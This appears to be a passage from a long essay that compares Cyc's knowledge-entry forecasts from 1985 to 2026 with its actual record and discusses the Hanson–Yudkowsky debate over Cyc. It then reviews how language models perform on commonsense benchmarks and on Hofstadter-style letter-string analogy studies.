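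Researchers in the 1990s also had little reason to think of it. Bostrom doubted that systems like Cyc would persuade sceptics, and he looked to neural networks that learn as a child does. He wrote that backpropagation, the usual method for training them, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that. The method has since been used to train language models with many billions of parameters.

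Later forecasters treated training as a separate problem. *Biological Anchors* describes how Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who published a long report on AI timelines in 2020, started from an estimate that the brain performs 10^16 operations a second. The number of operations needed for training can't be calculated directly from that speed, so she assumed about 10^15 parameters and applied trends from past machine-learning projects. The result was at least 10^30 operations, 50,000 times the estimate for GPT-4, and more if a system received feedback on its performance only after a long delay.

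*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks such forecasts against figures from Epoch. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but she underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected better training methods to improve efficiency by about 30 per cent a year. The actual figure was about 200 per cent, so each year a given result took a third as much computation as the year before. The computation companies used for training grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Extrapolating that rate over the three years after GPT-4's release gives about 10^27 operations for the largest training runs of 2026.

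By these figures, better methods contributed almost as much each year as additional computing did. The two are hard to separate because researchers usually learn which methods work by training many models, and faster computers let them train more.

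## Cyc's forecasts against its record, 1985–2026

Moravec could check his forecasts against published chip speeds. Lenat's forecasts for Cyc depended on how fast people could write assertions, how many assertions Cyc needed, and whether it would then start to learn by reading. He gave dates for all of this over some 20 years:

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988, all 30,000 by 1993 | The group changed its method first |
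| Late 1980s | 5 million entries by mid-1990, 50 million by the end of 1994 | About 1 million assertions in 1995 |
| 1990 | Learning mostly by reading from about 1995 | Staff still checked every assertion by hand in 2023 |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language and learning within ten years | In a 2006 trial, about half of the facts Cyc gathered from text were right |
| 1997–1998 | General intelligence by 2020 or 2025, according to *BusinessWeek* and *Forbes* | Cyc did not reach it |
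| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 15 million in 2015 |
| 2005 | Cyc at work inside countless programs, perhaps after two more decades | A few corporate customers |

### The threshold that was due in 1995

The 1985 plan gave Lenat's group eight years to encode the encyclopedia, after which, from 1993, they would apply Cyc to commercial work and to problems in AI. But the staff soon turned from the articles to the knowledge the articles left out, and around 1990 they began re-entering the knowledge base in its new logical language. By 1993 the number of finished articles no longer mattered to them.

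In the late 1980s the Cyc group reported half a million entries. It expected about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994, when it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly from online texts. Lenat's 1995 article reports about a million hand-written assertions, a fiftieth of the 1994 forecast. The two numbers may not count the same things, because Cyc's language had changed in between. The article also mentions "millions more" assertions that Cyc had inferred from the hand-written ones and stored.

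In 1990, Lenat and Guha still expected to reach the knowledge threshold around 1995. They thought that by about 2000 nobody would consider having a computer without Cyc. Copeland singled out their book's prediction that Cyc would have "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge" early in the twenty-first century. He also saw little reason to take seriously their estimate of a 50 to 60 per cent chance of success, since nobody knew whether any machine of this kind could be intelligent.

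That estimate was nevertheless the most careful of Lenat's forecasts. Someone who gives a project a 55 per cent chance expects it to fail almost half the time, so one failure does not prove them wrong. The dates are easier to check, but they depend on where the threshold was, and Lenat's figures for that varied widely:

| Stated in | Knowledge needed before Cyc could learn mostly by itself |
|---|---|
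| 1987 | 200,000 to 500,000 frames, or perhaps 1 to 3 million assertions |
| Late 1980s | About 50 million entries |
| 1990 | 10 to 50 per cent of common sense |
| 1991 | About 10 million facts |
| 1995 | About a million axioms |
| 2015 | Slightly more than the 15 million assertions it then had |

The 1990 figure was the highest. Lenat and Guha believed that they had entered a million assertions and that this was about 0.1 per cent of common sense. All of common sense would then be a billion assertions, and the threshold would lie between 100 million and 500 million. They would have had to write at least 20 million assertions a year to reach it by 1995.

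Because the threshold was so uncertain, Lenat could always answer that Cyc needed more knowledge. But by the 2020s Cyc had about 30 million assertions, more than the thresholds forecast in 1987, 1991, 1995 and 2015. If any of those forecasts had been right, Cyc should have been learning mostly by itself.

### Reading by 2005

In 1995 Lenat no longer gave a year for the threshold. He wrote that Cyc was moving towards the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and that the group had very high hopes for both in the next ten years. He added that only experience would show whether the applications he had in mind needed Cyc at all.

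He thought that within a decade Cyc could help a word processor check the content of a document, for example by pointing out that an author had promised to discuss something later and never did. In 2002 Stanford Magazine still described this as something Cyc might make possible, along with e-mail programs that would summarise and answer messages. No such word processor was on sale by 2005.

Early reports on Cyc's reading had sounded encouraging. Guha and Lenat wrote in 1994 that Cyc could parse about 75 per cent of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. When it also recognised all the names, it could translate most of those sentences into its own language about as well as the staff did. These were the group's own measurements. To learn from a sentence, Cyc must also determine whether it is true, which microtheory it belongs in, and how it fits with what is already in the knowledge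 base.

In 2006 Cycorp described a system that did more of this work. It searched for sentences that might fill gaps in the knowledge base, translated them, and used Cyc to discard any that conflicted with existing assertions. Human reviewers judged about half of the rest correct.

Reviewing Cyc's candidate assertions might still have saved the staff some time, even if only half were correct. Lenat later estimated that writing and testing one rule by hand took about 80 minutes. If a reviewer needed five minutes to judge a candidate, the staff would get one correct assertion every ten minutes on average. But Cyc could not have learned unsupervised at that level of accuracy, because half of what it added would have been false, and it would have used those falsehoods to judge the next candidates.

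### Volunteers and OpenCyc

By 2001 Lenat was counting on volunteers as well as reading to expand Cyc's knowledge. A graph he drew for the journalist Clive Thompson showed Cyc growing slowly from 1985 to 2000, while the staff entered knowledge, and then rapidly as thousands or millions of people contributed over the Internet. Lenat expected Cyc to have 100 million assertions by 2007, as many as he thought a typical person knew. He predicted that by about 2011 Cyc would have read everything and talked to everyone willing to teach it, and could learn more only by doing experiments.

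The 2001 graph resembled the one Lenat and Feigenbaum had published in 1987, but the curve now rose because more people were typing in knowledge, rather than because Cyc was getting better at reading. Hand entry had always allowed this if enough people could be found.

To attract them, Cycorp released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc. The first version, in spring 2002, contained 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts, about 4 per cent of the full knowledge base. The last, in 2012, had 239,000 concepts and nearly 2.1 million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. From 2006, Cycorp also gave researchers free access to a larger version, ResearchCyc. An online game called FACTory asked players whether statements were true, false or nonsense, and scored their answers by whether they matched the majority view.

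Lenat said some people played the game for 50 hours a month, but Cycorp never published how many assertions came from it. The company stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017 because, it said, people had come to mistake this fragment of Cyc for the whole system. ResearchCyc disappeared around 2019.

Wikipedia, which started in 2001, showed that volunteers would write enormous amounts of knowledge without pay. But they could write it in ordinary sentences, while a contributor to Cyc had to choose the right relation, concepts and microtheory. Jordi Conesa and colleagues studied ResearchCyc in 2010 and found more than 20,000 microtheories, some 50 levels down in the hierarchy. They reported that even a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one. Games such as FACTory avoided this difficulty, but players could only judge statements that Cyc already had.

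### Thirty million assertions

Cycorp did not publish yearly accounts. The record has to be put together from Lenat's articles and talks, interviews with reporters, and the company's brochures:

| Year | Assertions | Labour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 person-years | |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million | 600 person-years | $60 million |
| 2015 | 15 million | | |
| 2017 | 24.5 million | | |
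| 2022 | 30 million | 2,000 person-years | $200 million |

The cost and labour figures are probably not independent. In both rows that have them, a person-year costs exactly $100,000, so someone may have calculated one from the other. The labour totals may also cover different kinds of work. The 1995 figure implies 10,000 assertions per person-year, while the next 500 person-years added only half a million, or about 1,000 per person-year. Later totals include programmers and people working for customers.

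The 1987 estimate for the first stage was 200 person-years and $50 million. Cyc took roughly ten times the labour and four times the money. It also ended up with far more knowledge than planned, since the planned million frames would have held perhaps 6 million assertions.

The number of assertions grew steadily:

```
1 million (1995) to 30 million (2022)  =  4.9 doublings in 27 years, or one every 5.5 years
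30 million to 100 million              =  1.7 doublings, or about 9.5 years more
```

At that rate Cyc would reach 100 million assertions in the early 2030s, about 25 years later than Lenat expected in 2001.

The cost per assertion also fell, from an average of $40 up to 2002 to about $5 over the following 20 years. Lenat and Feigenbaum had thought this possible, as the staff found more to copy. But the rates of entry suggest that the staff moved on to simpler facts, which would also have lowered the cost. Lenat's figure of 80 minutes was for a rule, while a million assertions in a person-century works out at about 12 minutes each. For a database on terrorism that Cycorp built after 2004, a lightly trained intelligence specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, most of them like "this group was founded in 1990".

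A count of Cyc's assertions adds up items that differ a hundredfold in the work they took, and probably as much in their usefulness. A rule about what people do when they are afraid can matter in thousands of situations, while the founding date of one group matters in very few. Lenat thought the number of assertions was unimportant. He said the same of the number of concepts, because Cyc could build a term for liquid nitrogen from "liquid form" and "nitrogen" without storing a new one.

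A better measure would be how often old knowledge helps with a new task. The best evidence for Cyc comes from its work for the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. If that is right, Cyc relied heavily on its general knowledge. But the figure doesn't show how much of that knowledge the task required. A chain of reasoning that goes from "aortic valve" through "body part" to "physical object" uses several old assertions, and an ordinary medical database could answer many of the same questions without them.

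### An imaginary crisis and a chemistry exam

After Pratt's short session in 1994, the most informative outside tests came from organisations that were paying for the work. Cycorp said Cyc had won the Pentagon test of July 1998 by a wide margin. That test was part of High Performance Knowledge Bases, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 1997 to 1999 to find out whether people could build large knowledge bases quickly.

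One of its tasks concerned an invented crisis in the Persian Gulf. The teams received background material and sample questions in advance, then had to answer new questions, such as what a country might gain or risk by a certain move. Graders assessed the answers and the explanations behind them. The teams had a few days to repair their systems before a second test. The organisers then changed the scenario and tested them again.

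This design tested Lenat's claims for Cyc better than a single exam would have, because a broad knowledge base should make repairs and extensions faster. But Cycorp was part of a larger team, led by the company Teknowledge, which combined parts from several groups, so the team's score only partly reflected Cyc's performance. Paul Cohen and colleagues also studied how often people building the new knowledge bases used existing terms. They found that some kinds of earlier knowledge helped much more than others. This supports Lenat's general idea, but it also means the size of a knowledge base is a poor guide to how much it will help.

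Project Halo compared Cyc with its competitors more directly. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded it through his company Vulcan as a first step towards a program that could tutor students in science. Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise each had four months to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry course for advanced American high-school students. They handed over their systems before receiving 100 new questions, half multiple-choice and half requiring longer answers. The teams translated the questions into their own formal languages, so the test did not measure whether the systems could read English. Chemistry professors graded the answers and the reasons given for them.

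Noah Friedland and colleagues reported the results in 2004. SRI's system did best, performing well enough for about a 3 on the five-point scale used for such exams, a score some universities accept for credit. Cycorp's came last. The graders found Cyc's explanations long and hard to follow. Cyc generated them with general-purpose methods, whereas the other teams had written theirs specially for chemistry. Cyc was also the slowest of the three systems. The teams' work cost roughly $10,000 per page of the textbook.

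A chemistry exam was an unfavourable test for Cyc, because its strength was common sense, which does not help with balancing equations. However, Lenat and Feigenbaum had promised that a program with broad knowledge would learn new subjects faster. Cyc was the only one of the three systems to start with over a million general assertions, yet in four months they gave it no visible advantage over the other two, which started with much less.

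Few later tests measured common sense itself. Lenat often used pairs of sentences, such as those about the police and the demonstrators, to show what statistical programs could not understand. Other researchers turned such sentences into a public test, but Cycorp never published a score for Cyc. Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who both favoured symbolic methods, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. Some organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private.

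### "Doneness" and the customers

In March 2016 Lenat described Cyc as essentially complete. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that he thought most of the knowledge still to be added was in specialities such as finance or oncology. Lucid, a new company, was to sell the technology. A personal assistant with Cyc's general knowledge was also in development, and might have become a version of Apple's Siri that made fewer silly mistakes.

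"Done" meant much less here than it had in the original plan, because a sales effort followed instead of years of learning from text. Cycorp had already taken most of its public documentation offline.

The work for the Cleveland Clinic shows what customers were buying. According to MIT Technology Review, doctors looking for patients for clinical studies could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". (A pericardial window is an opening that surgeons make in the sac around the heart.) The system worked in four steps:

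1. A doctor typed a request in English.
2. Cyc matched words and phrases to fragments of its formal language, and used its general and medical knowledge to rule out combinations that made no sense.
3. The doctor clicked on the fragments that matched what he or she had meant, and Cyc combined them into a single formal query.
4. Cyc searched the clinic's records and displayed the answers with its reasons.

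The terrorism database, which covered more than 2,000 people and 6,500 attacks, worked much the same way. In both cases the user resolved the ambiguities that remained after the second step. This is sensible for a doctor with one question, but a program that learns by reading has no user to resolve the ambiguities in each sentence.

Government agencies, many of them in defence and intelligence, supplied about half of Cycorp's income in the early 2000s. Other customers used Cyc to manage medical vocabularies, find weak points in computer networks or monitor a bank's systems. Lenat told the journalist Lamont Wood in 2005 that perhaps half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

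People mostly judged the results by examples, as they had with Pratt's session and Lenat's talk in 2000. *U.S. News & World Report* wrote in 2003 that Cyc had predicted anthrax attacks by post six months before they happened. In another exercise, it suggested that terrorists might attack the Hoover Dam with a thousand trained dolphins carrying explosives. Without a list of everything Cyc predicted, nobody can tell whether the anthrax forecast came from skill or luck.

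Cycorp usually had between 50 and 200 employees, who owned nearly all of it, and Lenat said it had always made a profit and never borrowed. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, a speaker from the company called it the last large expert-systems company still in business. Lenat died in August 2023. In 2025 Cycorp was still offering its software to companies, although its most recent publicly recorded release, version 6.1, was from November 2017. By 2026 it had not shown a version of Cyc that learned by reading on its own.

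### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content

In 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed an argument they had begun on the Extropians list ten years earlier about whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought a mind's architecture might make this possible. He considered EURISKO perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving program anyone had built, and said that Lenat had been wasting his life on Cyc ever since.

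Hanson answered in a post called "I Heart CYC". He pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that architecture was overrated and that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Anyone who admired EURISKO, he argued, should take that conclusion seriously. Hanson acknowledged the complaints about Cyc's use of logic, its reliance on encyclopedia articles, its emphasis on answering questions over acting, and its secrecy, but he thought any project of that size would attract them. No other knowledge base came close in size, breadth and integration, so if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, the builders of a better architecture would want to import Cyc's knowledge.

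If intelligence depends mostly on a large stock of content, a clever new design gives its owner only a small lead, because the owner still has to collect or buy the content.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had almost no knowledge to import. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play just as well, because its rules and search do not depend on what the pieces are called. He thought Cyc would retain knowledge of a few small mathematical structures but none of the real world. It also lacked most of the abilities he expected a mind to have, such as reasoning with probabilities, making decisions, sensing and acting.

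Hanson objected that conversation is also a form of action. If somebody replaced every word a person heard or spoke with a random string, that person could no longer talk to anyone but would not have lost any knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France" in the right order without teaching it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc.

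The renaming test is less damaging to Cyc than Yudkowsky suggested. If someone renamed everything in the assertions about Napoleon and Wellington, the inference engine would still conclude that one unnamed thing continued after another had stopped, because it only compares symbols. Cyc would lose its link to English, but that link was a set of entries in the knowledge base, and renaming the English words on both sides would preserve it.

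The test does show how little remains to tie the symbols to the world. With a few dozen assertions, the same structure could describe two kings, two companies or two candles. Each further assertion rules out some of these alternatives, so Hanson could say that size was what Cyc needed. Yudkowsky could say that no number of such assertions lets a program notice when one of them is false. Unlike a robot, which can look at a candle, Cyc could only compare what people had typed about candles with other things people had typed.

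Later developments have not supported Hanson's prediction about importing. Although researchers could use ResearchCyc for more than a decade, no leading AI developer is known to have built a system on Cyc's knowledge base. This alone does not show that knowledge was unimportant, because developers may have found an easier source of it.

### Why Cyc did not start to read

When Cyc missed a forecast date, Lenat usually said that it needed more knowledge. Pratt's findings partly support him, since a program that has never been told that bread is not a drink will misread some sentences about bread. But the knowledge base later grew to 20 times its 2001 size and several times what the 1987 plan required, and reading still did not take over from hand entry.

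In a 2023 paper with Marcus on what language models might learn from Cyc, Lenat wrote that staff still checked each assertion by hand, and he presented understanding ordinary language as the main obstacle. Under the original plan, knowledge would remove that obstacle. If Cyc had nearly enough knowledge in 2015, as Lenat said at the time, its reading should have improved quickly according to the theory. Either the threshold was much higher than he thought, or knowledge of this kind was not enough.

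Slow inference made the problem worse. If each of ten words in a sentence has three meanings, there are 3^10, or about 59,000, combinations, and a program that uses common sense to choose between them must rule out nearly all of them quickly. Cycorp responded by adding specialised inference engines. Lenat counted 2 in 1986, 20 in 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022. The most general engine was so slow that the system ran faster without it, and the company switched it off in 2010.

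Cyc's many specialised reasoning engines are evidence against the premise that existing methods of reasoning were good enough. When Cyc ran out of time on a problem, the staff often asked a human expert how to solve it and wrote the expert's shortcut into the system. In an online discussion, anonymous former employees wrote that programmers had sometimes hand-built the answers for a demonstration, and that Lenat believed Cyc had worked them out from general principles. Nobody has confirmed this, but it fits the large number of specialised engines.

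Cyc's formal language explains more of its failure to read. Every assertion needed one exact meaning, as with the grebe's small wings, but people writing ordinary English often have no exact meaning in mind. Cycorp published few translations from English, and those were of sentences such as "Bill Clinton sleeps", which require few choices about meaning. The doctor at the Cleveland Clinic made choices of this kind by clicking on fragments, and Cyc would have had to make them without help to read on its own.

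ABBYY, a software firm founded in Moscow with no connection to Cyc, had similar trouble. Starting in the 1990s, it spent more than $80 million on a translation system meant to convert each sentence into a universal formal description of its meaning and then into the other language. By the early 2010s it had concluded that it could not compete with Google, whose program learned to translate from statistics on enormous amounts of text. ABBYY's experience makes it less likely that Cyc failed to read only because of Lenat's choices.

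Cycorp's isolation probably harmed the evidence about Cyc more than it harmed the program. Outside researchers might have found basic omissions earlier and connected Cyc to statistical methods before 2006. But dozens of trained people at the company had full access for decades, and isolation does not explain why they could not get Cyc to read. It does make the other explanations hard to separate. An outsider would need the complete knowledge base to remove half of the assertions and measure how much worse Cyc reads, or to keep the assertions and replace the inference engines. Cycorp has not published such an experiment.

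## Language models on the problems of both programmes, 2022–2026

Lenat expected Cyc to start learning from text only after people had written down a large part of common sense. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text, learn from text from the beginning without any hand-written facts, so they are a direct test of his claim. They also provide evidence about Hofstadter's programme, because researchers have given them letter-string puzzles like Copycat's, which they were not designed to solve.

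### Common sense from ordinary text

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cyc's staff looked for unstated knowledge. The staff took random passages and found places where the writer had relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Here "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", it refers to the barn. The staff would write down that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They would then generalise to "animals have heads" and add that a horse has only one head, shares it with no other horse and keeps it for life.

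A language model picks up the same regularities indirectly. During training it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows. The lower the probability of the actual word, the larger the error. Suppose the passage about the wet head continues "Somebody should dry the", and the next word is "horse":

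```
"horse" and "barn" equally likely:   log2(1/0.50)  =  1 bit of error
"horse" at 95 per cent:              log2(1/0.95)  =  0.07 bits of error
```

The training program then changes the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over billions of passages, the model improves if its parameters reflect that horses have heads and barns have roofs. No text has to state this, as long as many texts mention horses tossing their heads and barn roofs leaking.

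Lenat and Marcus thought text left out too much for learning from it to be enough. A search for "Do people believe that cats can breathe?" finds tens of millions of pages on related questions but no answer to this one, because everyone knows it. They reported that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. But writers reveal many facts they never state. A story about firefighters giving oxygen to a cat makes sense only if cats breathe, and a model that predicts such stories well must have something that affects its predictions as knowing that fact would. Cyc's staff used similar evidence to infer unstated facts from encyclopedia articles, though they could also draw on what they already knew.

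Pairs of sentences like Lenat's about the police and the demonstrators give one measure of how far this has worked. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues made them into a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge, after the author of SHRDLU. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and others, reports that language models with extra training on such sentences were scoring above 90 per cent by 2019. On WinoGrande, a much larger collection of similar problems, people score about 94 per cent, and OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday scene, GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent, about the same as people.

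These results leave little doubt that text contains much of the knowledge that Lenat thought people would have to enter. They are weaker evidence that a model can use this knowledge whenever it is relevant. ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether he dies during the play, it replied that there was no way to know. Cyc would need only one general assertion, that anyone who commits suicide dies, to get this right every time. This is one anecdote about a chatbot since replaced by newer ones, but it illustrates a kind of inconsistency that a multiple-choice score can hide.

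### The knowledge threshold after GPT-3

In Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 graph, the rate of learning from language starts near zero and overtakes the rate of hand entry only at the knowledge threshold. They were right that a system with no knowledge learns very little from each sentence. GPT-3's original training text contained over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 2,000 years to finish it.

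However, the graph compared how much a program could learn in a given time, not from one sentence. A computer can process so much text that even a tiny gain from each sentence adds up to more than a team of people can type. Lenat and Feigenbaum had neither the text nor the computers to try this in 1987, so hand entry was a more reasonable choice then than it looks now.

Their more general premise, that existing knowledge speeds up learning, has held up better. A trained language model can often apply a new rule after a single example in its prompt, which an untrained one cannot do. Lenat wrongly thought that people had to supply the initial knowledge. People still contributed by hand to the version of GPT-3 that researchers later tested on letter strings, but they did so after OpenAI had trained the model on text. They judged its answers, and OpenAI used those judgements to train it further.

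Lenat also had a more demanding idea of "reading", in which Cyc would turn each sentence into an assertion with one exact meaning, decide whether it was true and record its source. Training a language model makes slight changes to a great many numbers and leaves no such record. Lenat and Marcus described a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. ChatGPT cited a nonexistent article in a real journal, by people who had published there. A model can therefore acquire common sense from text without being able to trace a particular claim to a source.

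### Joining language models to Cyc

In 2016 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that machine learning would remain flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. He argued this in more detail in his paper with Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone. Marcus (2023), in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, recalled that Lenat knew he did not have much time left and asked for help finishing a short manuscript. It came out on 31 July 2023, a month before Lenat's death.

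The paper lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. Among them are explaining its answers, drawing analogies, keeping track of what other people know and withdrawing conclusions when new information arrives. Lenat and Marcus thought that the language models of 2023 struggled with most of these. They illustrated Cyc's approach with a question about someone who sees their daughter take her first step: is that person smiling? The argument runs as follows:

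1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
2. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
3. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has accomplished something.
4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

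A user can inspect every step and reject any that seems wrong. But each assertion is only usually true. The argument uses six general assertions, and if each holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six hold in only about 74 per cent of cases. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that long chains could lead to errors, and proposed that logic and language models check each other. They suggested five ways to combine them:

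- Cyc could look for false statements in a language model's answers.
- Cyc could infer millions or billions of basic truths that people rarely write down, for use as training text.
- A language model could translate English into Cyc's formal language, and Cyc could correct the translations.
- Cyc could work out what follows from a conversation and pass the conclusions to the language model.
- Cyc could look for a chain of reasoning that supports an answer, and give the sources for each step.

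Most of these depend on the third, because Cyc cannot check or explain an English sentence until something has translated it. Lenat and Marcus reported that they asked GPT-3 to translate an English question about whether "you" had touched something blue in the French capital on a certain day in September 2022. The result amazed Cyc's staff at first glance, but it represented the date as touching the object, had no term for "you", and gave several relations the wrong names or the wrong kinds of arguments.

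To improve this, they proposed using the rather stiff English that Cyc could already generate from its assertions. A language model would translate that English back into the formal language, and Cyc would compare the result with the original assertion. The original would serve as the correct answer for each exercise, with no new work by people. They reported no results, and practice on Cyc's simple English might not have helped a model much with newspapers.

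The fifth proposal had a precedent in a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had found statistical links between mutations and diseases, many of them meaningless, and Cyc looked for a causal explanation of each. In one example, a mutation lay next to a gene whose protein took part in a chain of reactions that eventually affected the patient's bones. The explanation also implied that the patient should have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the database. The statistics did not come from a language model, and Lenat and Marcus did not report how many of Cyc's explanations were right.

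AlphaGeometry, a related system that Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, joined a language model to an inference engine for geometry. The engine derives everything it can from a diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests an additional point or line, and the engine tries again. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 problems from international olympiads, while the combined system solved 25. This supports the view that the two methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. It is weak evidence for adding Cyc to a language model, because geometry needs only a small set of exact rules, while common sense needs a very large number of inexact ones.

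Outside researchers have had difficulty testing the proposal with Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) addresses Lenat and Marcus's list but uses a different reasoning method, and notes that Cyc is complex and proprietary.

### GPT-3 and 57 students

Hofstadter's letter strings require so little knowledge that a model's enormous stock of facts should give it no great advantage. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used six kinds of change, including replacing a letter by its successor, removing a repeated letter and sorting a jumbled string. They made problems harder by adding what they called generalisations, which are ways in which the second string differs from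 the first:

```
none:    abcd -> abce     ijkl         -> ?
one:     abcd -> abce     iijjkkll     -> ?
three:   abc  -> abd      llxkkxjjxiix -> ?
```

The last string doubles the letters, reverses their order and puts an irrelevant x after each pair.

GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students solved 60 per cent of the problems, GPT-3 would solve about 73 per cent. Its lead came mainly from problems without generalisations. Each additional generalisation roughly halved GPT-3's odds but reduced the students' by only about a third. The kinds of problem that were harder for the students tended to be harder for GPT-3 too.

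GPT-3 did well on puzzles that carried a pattern from letters to another subject, such as changing "cold, cool, warm" in the same way that abc changes to abd. These puzzles resemble the one about letters and planets that Forbus and colleagues had used to criticise Copycat. Nobody had entered a link between the alphabet and temperature into GPT-3.

Webb and colleagues counted only one answer to each problem as correct, and chose it by intuition. Melanie Mitchell, who had programmed Copycat, objected in 2023 that such puzzles have no single right answer. Hofstadter's group had been most interested in puzzles such as xyz, where people disagree about the answer. An accuracy score based on one expected answer gives a model no credit for finding a better one.

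### Shuffled alphabets

Letter-string puzzles had also been on the web for years, and Webb and colleagues acknowledged during peer review that GPT-3's training text might have included some. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, therefore made puzzles that were unlikely to have appeared anywhere. They shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order at the start of each problem. They also changed the size of the step from one letter to two:

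```
alphabet:   xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
example:    xylk  ->  xylb
problem:    tnjr  ->  ?
```

In this alphabet, b comes two places after k and a comes two places after r, so the answer is tnja. A person who understands the instruction has to look up the letters but needs no new idea.

GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10 per cent on four of the six kinds of problem. It stayed close to the original level on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which do not require finding a new letter in the alphabet. The 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well as they had with ordinary letters. According to Hodel and West, Webb had expected people to find the altered problems much harder too.

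GPT-3 did better when Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet without changing the step than when they did both. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 that such puzzles also require counting places in an unfamiliar list. They reported that GPT-4 could solve them when it was able to write and run short programs for the counting. If so, the failures were partly due to difficulty with counting, though people managed the same counting without a computer.

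Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and recruited 263 people online. They also checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after another one in an altered alphabet. These are the proportions of correct answers across all the alphabets they used, including the ordinary one:

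| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| One | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Two | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabets became less familiar. On the hardest problems, people failed about three times out of four. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people transfer a simple rule more reliably than these models did, but much weaker evidence about the inventive analogies that most interested Hofstadter.

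Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness in GPT-4 on puzzles made of rows and columns of digits. Webb and colleagues had always left the bottom right position blank. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 per cent. The underlying patterns were the same, so GPT-4's earlier success had depended partly on the layout.

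### Children and newer models

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues compared four newer models with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. Each attempted five kinds of problem with ordinary letters, with the Greek alphabet, and with an ordered list of symbols such as % and #. The researchers told the children that the unfamiliar characters were a secret code. The models attempted slightly altered versions of the problems about 55 times each.

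| | Ordinary letters | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

GPT-4o nearly matched the adults on ordinary letters, but the children beat it on symbols. In a separate test, the models only had to find the character one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this well in all three alphabets, so an inability to find neighbouring symbols does not explain its poor results on symbol puzzles. Overall, the models had more trouble finding a character two places away than one, which supports part of Webb's reply.

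The models had some help, including a worked example that the people did not see, but Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, so a model could not write out its steps before answering. OpenAI and other developers have since trained models to do this, often at great length. Lewis and Mitchell expressly left such reasoning models for later work, so their results do not establish a limit on today's systems.

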